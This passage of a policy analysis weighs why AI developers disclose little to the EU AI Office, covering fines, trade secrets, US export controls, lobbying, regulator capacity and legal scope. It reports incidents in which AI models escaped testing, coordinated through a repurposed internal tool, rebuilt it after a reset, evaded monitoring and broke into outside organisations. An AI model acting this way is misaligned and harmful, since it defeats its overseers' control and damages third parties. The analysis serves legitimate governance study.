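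The law protects staff who speak to regulators better than those who speak to evaluators. Signatories to the Code promise not to retaliate against people who give the competent authorities information about systemic risks. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff when they report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or supervisors and suitable colleagues. As Kodama and Chen, who work at METR, describe them, neither protection expressly covers private conversations with an outside evaluator.

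### A comparison with California

SB 53 offers another way to test for fear of fines, because developers must report some of the same dangers to California under much smaller penalties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine several hundred times larger in the EU. If companies withhold information because of the size of the fine, they should describe the same event more candidly to California than to the AI Office.

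Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But California's list of reportable events differs from the EU's and may exclude most of the incidents of 2026. So if a developer reports a break-in to the AI Office but not to California, the difference may reflect the reporting rules rather than its willingness to disclose.

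The deadlines also differ. The Code requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, so the AI Office could easily hear of one before California does. That early report, with few details, might then look less candid than the fuller one California receives ten days later.

The summaries that large developers must send California every three months, or on another agreed schedule, would make a fairer comparison. They cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developers' internal use of their models, so they could include unsolved hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. If a weakness appeared in a company's summary but not in its Model Report to the AI Office, that would be a real sign of suppression, provided both documents covered the same model and the company knew about the weakness when it wrote them.

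Neither California nor the developers appear to have published the number or contents of the incident reports companies have filed under SB 53, so the law provides no evidence yet on whether fear of enforcement discourages disclosure. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which may allow a further comparison at the federal level.

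## Do trade secrets, US policy or political strategy explain it better?

A company might keep something from the AI Office even if the Office could never fine it. It might be protecting its designs, obeying its own government or bargaining over the rules. It might doubt that the Office can handle the material, or its lawyers might think the Act doesn't apply. Each reason would need a different remedy. For example, a promise of lower fines for candour would not persuade a developer to share a model if its government had asked it not to share the model abroad.

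### Trade secrets and leaks

A document about a model's weaknesses may also reveal how the company built it, which could help rivals and attackers. A company worried about this would guard its designs and training methods from everyone, including bodies that can't fine it. It would talk more freely about failures that reveal nothing about the design, and it would share more with a recipient that had secure systems, even if that recipient could impose large fines.

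The industry made the trade secrets argument while experts were still drafting the Code of Practice. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that the draft demanded too much technical detail. Its examples of trade secrets are how a model's architecture departs from standard practice and information about "each step or stage" of training. It also opposes giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access, on the grounds that companies normally admitted only selected testers under strict security and confidentiality rules.

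These objections are mostly about revealing how a model works. The paper doesn't argue that a failed safety test is a trade secret. Trade secrecy therefore better explains why the companies were slow to describe their training data than why their accounts of break-ins were incomplete. In October the Commission reportedly wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU, and a rival would gain little from the answer.

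OpenAI has also discussed its internal systems in public. On 5 August, three days after the Commission gained the power to fine it, two of its staff spent 40 minutes at the Black Hat security conference reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion. Küsters summarises their talk in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. Copies of the model had turned an internal tool for distributing code into a message board, where they shared ways of breaking out of their test environment. OpenAI reset the board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The company's monitoring missed all of this, and staff discovered it about two months later because of an unrelated outage.

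OpenAI would probably not have given that talk if it had been determined to hide its internal set-up or to keep its failures from the AI Office. But Hugging Face had already published a long report, so OpenAI had less left to hide.

EU law also gives companies some protection against leaks. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. Companies may still doubt that this is enough, because nobody can undo a leak and the risk grows with each recipient. If each agency with access to a secret had a 2% chance of leaking it, the risk of a leak would be 2% with one British institute and about 42% with an agency in each of the EU's 27 member states. A company could prefer the British institute for this reason alone.

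Security is the most convincing explanation when the thing to be shared is itself dangerous, as Mythos was. After Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the two sides had to agree on "secure access" on the European side, according to a source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The Commission plans to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026. Security will be a less convincing explanation if companies still withhold their models once the platform is running.

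A company may also cite trade secrets because it fears fines, and the position paper mixes the two concerns. Beside its trade-secret examples, it warns that readers could misinterpret figures on computing resources. On copyright, it objects that the draft would make companies prove their compliance "proactively" and so reverse the burden of proof. This objection suggests a fear of enforcement, since a company worried only about its rivals would have no reason to care who bore the burden of proof.

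The AI Office could distinguish fear of leaks from fear of fines by offering to read sensitive documents at a company's premises without taking copies. This would remove most of the risk of a leak without reducing the risk of a fine, so a company that still refused would probably be worried about something other than its secrets.

### The American government

The US government can stop American developers from sharing their models abroad. If US policy kept the models from EU bodies, access should have changed when that policy did. Foreign agencies that can't fine anyone should also have lost access, while American agencies kept it. We wouldn't expect any of this if developers withheld the models because they feared the AI Act.

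In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to its Mythos model to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were now subject to export controls, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Fable 5 is a version of the same model with stronger safeguards, meant for the general public. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, and the company responded by switching both models off for everyone.

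| Date (2026) | American decision | Access for European bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | White House reportedly opposes wider access to Mythos | UK AISI has tested it, EU bodies have not |
| 12 June | Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | ENISA loses the access Anthropic had just offered |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 allowed for selected American organisations | No change for ENISA |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Commission says the next day that ENISA still has no effective access |
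| September | White House asks to test new models before UK AISI does | ENISA starts testing Mythos 5, UK AISI does not receive Mythos 5.1 |
| October | White House reportedly drops the request | Developers may give UK AISI early access again |

The events of June are the best evidence for this explanation. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU lost its promised access days after securing it through weeks of negotiation. The AI Act's fines, Anthropic's secrets and the AI Office's staffing did not change between 11 and 13 June, so the American order must have been responsible. The EU evidently thought so too, since it raised the matter with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

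The September request was more directly about foreign testers. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Stan, a senior official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. Anthropic was already coordinating wider access to Mythos 5.1 with the US government, so at least for that model, sharing with foreign bodies involved consulting Washington.

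But ENISA didn't get Mythos 5 as soon as the export controls ended. It was testing the model by 10 September, about ten weeks later. American policy may have caused part of this delay, because Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations after 30 June. But Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Anthropic and the EU had also spent months arguing over the nature and scope of the access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept their access to the older Mythos preview throughout. It is unclear why ENISA couldn't have used the preview in the meantime.

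OpenAI moved much faster under the same government. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had also faced American pressure, having limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the administration's request. So an American developer could supply an EU agency quickly, at least when Washington didn't object.

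US policy is also a poor explanation for gaps in what companies said about incidents. No public report suggests that the US government asked them to keep the break-ins from the Commission, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the break-ins in July, within weeks of the export controls.

The June order does not show that the US wanted to keep European regulators ignorant, either. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that officials wanted the models taken down for everyone. They reportedly first asked Anthropic to do this voluntarily. The only legal tool immediately available was export control, which regulates what foreigners may receive and gives no obvious power over Americans using an American model at home. In his view, this is why the order singled out foreigners.

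His account also makes it harder to separate American control from fear of enforcement as causes. Officials acted after Amazon, and reportedly others, told them of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and fixable, and that other companies' models could produce similar results. The government still forced two products off the market, reportedly after a 90-minute ultimatum. Other developers could reasonably conclude that a safety weakness can seriously harm a company once a government learns of it. That is also a risk of enforcement, but it comes from Washington, so leniency from the AI Office wouldn't reduce it.

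### Bargaining over the rules

Companies may also share or withhold information to influence the rules. A company that only feared punishment would try to avoid attention, while one that was bargaining would have reason to refuse openly, particularly while officials were still writing or revising the law.

In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign the Code of Practice, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, so a company mainly concerned with avoiding scrutiny would probably have signed. But signing also gives the AI Office a list of promises to check, and a lawyer worried about fines might have advised against it. Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty doesn't show whether Meta refused out of fear of fines or for another reason.

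xAI is easier to interpret. It signed the safety chapter, which contains the main reporting duties, and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. It said that parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. If xAI had mainly feared what the AI Office might do with safety information, it should have rejected the chapter it signed.

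The lobbying over the Code was partly about how much companies would have to report. The position paper in the German register proposed removing a requirement that companies report every six months on how well they were following their own safety frameworks. It argued that the reports would be redundant and take engineers away from safety work. The final Code calls for an assessment at least once a year. The change suited the companies, but many others also commented on the drafts, and the experts may have had their own reasons for making it.

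Developers have had some success in Washington too. Chatham House reports that an American executive order of 2 June asked them to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before release, and that the period was reportedly 90 days until they lobbied against it. After the summer's break-ins, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. A company that hopes to help write the standards has a reason to appear open in the meantime.

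That may be part of why OpenAI offered the Commission a cyber model in May, when Anthropic was facing criticism for not sharing Mythos. LaCasse reports that George Osborne, who made the offer, said it was meant to ensure that Europe's institutions and utilities were "properly defended". OpenAI may have meant that and also welcomed the favourable comparison with Anthropic.

Political strategy can explain almost anything a company does. It could mean that OpenAI shares a model to win goodwill, or that Meta refuses to sign because it wants weaker rules. Testing this explanation requires evidence of what a company was trying to achieve, and no public document shows a developer withholding safety information as a bargaining tactic. Some refusals that look political may have had other causes. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in May, citing short notice, but one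 of its technical staff answered their questions at a hearing on 14 July, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

Companies may also lobby to reduce their exposure to enforcement, since they can't be fined for breaking a rule that no longer exists. A company that feared fines and one that only disliked paperwork would both have wanted fewer reports. Any difference between them would appear after the rules were final, when the company that feared fines would still choose its words carefully, while the other would file what was due and answer follow-up questions readily.

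### Can the AI Office handle what it receives?

A developer gets little from sharing a model or a hazard report with a body that lacks the staff to understand it or the systems to protect it. If this lack of capacity is the main obstacle, we would expect companies to favour capable testers, whether or not those testers can impose fines. We would also expect them to share more with the AI Office as it hires people, even though its power to fine stays the same.

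The AI Office has had trouble hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that in autumn 2025, more than a year after its launch, the Office still had no lead scientific adviser or head of its safety unit. It advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. It could hire only EU citizens, and recruitment took months. UK AISI, which can recruit from nearly every country and pay more than usual civil service rates, had about 250 employees. At least two people had left the AI Office for UK AISI that year.

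The unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 people by the time the Commission could impose fines, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Commission's guidance names four systemic risks for the unit to cover: biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. That averages nine people per risk, and they also have to read Model Reports. In May, five MEPs from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

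These shortages help explain why UK AISI tested Mythos months before any EU body did. The AI Office also lacked a record of handling dangerous models safely, which companies look for before they trust a tester. Hiring could not quickly solve this, because the Office could not build that record until companies gave it models.

But ENISA received GPT-6 Astra within about a week, before the EU's secure testing platform was ready, so the lack of a finished platform didn't make sharing impossible, at least for a model that OpenAI was releasing anyway. Staffing is an even weaker explanation for incomplete accounts of incidents. A team of 36 is large enough to read a description of how a model broke into three organisations, and the AI Office reportedly knew enough to find the documents it received from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient.

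The Office has since become stronger. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. If companies become more open as a result, it will be hard to tell whether more skilled staff earned their trust or made them expect to be caught. Confiding in a small office is less useful, but hiding things from it is also easier, and in the economic models a low chance of detection discourages firms from reporting their own violations.

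Looking at what kind of information increases would help show why it does. Trust should lead companies to volunteer more about hazards the Office would never have found, while a greater chance of being caught should mainly produce more reports of events the Office probably would have found.

### Does the Act cover a model that nobody can buy?

Some companies may have disclosed little because their lawyers thought the law didn't require it. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. If companies relied on this exemption, we would expect them to have reported incidents involving models on sale but said nothing, or spoken only informally, about incidents in testing.

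Küsters thinks the exemption covers the Hugging Face intrusion. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. The duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market. On this reading, the AI Office had no clear right to a report on what he considers the most consequential AI security incident so far.

Other lawyers and researchers disagree, for several reasons:

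- **The test reached real systems.** The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A legal dispute would turn on whether a closed test becomes a real-world one when the model escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act could not create "a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world.
- **Internal use can count as deployment.** Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption as covering only the period before any deployment, inside or outside the company. One of its researchers, Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four ways of bringing internally deployed models under the Act, along with the objections to them. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because they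 keep it in-house.
- **The model affected outsiders.** Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's guide, advises that a purely internal model is generally outside the Act, but only if it isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. A model that breaks into other people's accounts could easily fail the second condition.
- **One of the models may have been on sale.** The Next Web reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, took part in the break-in. MLex describes the models as unreleased, and OpenAI has said that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption would be a poor defence for its part in the attack.

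The Commission told MLex that internal use, including testing of this kind, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, an MEP who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

Doubt about whether the Act applied fits some of the record well. It could explain why OpenAI had sent no formal report about RubyGems by mid-September, and why Anthropic is known only to have briefed the Commission about its models' intrusions. A company that wanted to help without conceding that the Act applied might well have briefed officials informally.

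However, OpenAI reportedly notified the EU of the Hugging Face intrusion under the Act, even though the case for exempting that incident was one of the strongest. The exemption also explains only why a company would not file a compulsory report. A company that also discloses nothing voluntarily about an exempt incident must have another reason.

Fear of fines could be that reason, because companies would have little cause to argue about the Act's scope if there were no penalty for breaking it. Suppose a company's models break into another firm and the Commission is certain to hear of it. Failing to make a required report would bring a €50 million fine, while reporting would add €10 million to the expected cost of an investigation. If the company's lawyers see a 40% chance that the Act applies, silence has an expected cost of €20 million, so the company reports. If they see a 10% chance, the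 expected cost of silence falls to €5 million and the company says nothing. Doubt about whether the law applies therefore has the same effect as a lower chance of being caught, and clear guidance from the Commission could increase reporting even if the fines stayed the same.

### Which causes fit which episodes?

In the table below, "yes" means the cause would lead us to expect the episode, "against" means it would lead us to expect the opposite, "partly" means it could have contributed, and a dash means it has little bearing on the episode. These judgements rest on the public record, and several would change if the companies' replies to the AI Office became public.

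| Episode | Fear of EU fines | Secrecy and security | US control | Political strategy | Capacity and trust | Legal scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta refuses to sign the Code (2025) | Partly | Partly | – | Yes | – | Partly |
| Large providers are slow to share information (March 2026) | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The AI Office has no access to Mythos (spring) | Partly | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | Yes |
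| ENISA loses the access it was promised (June) | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| OpenAI and Anthropic tell the Commission about break-ins (July) | Against | Against | – | Partly | Against | Against |
| OpenAI doesn't promptly disclose the wiki and RubyGems episodes (to September) | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | – | Yes |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI (September) | – | Partly | Yes | – | Against | – |
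| OpenAI gives ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week (September) | Against | Against | Against | Yes | Against | – |
| The AI Office finds volunteered documents insufficient (October) | Yes | Partly | – | Partly | – | Yes |
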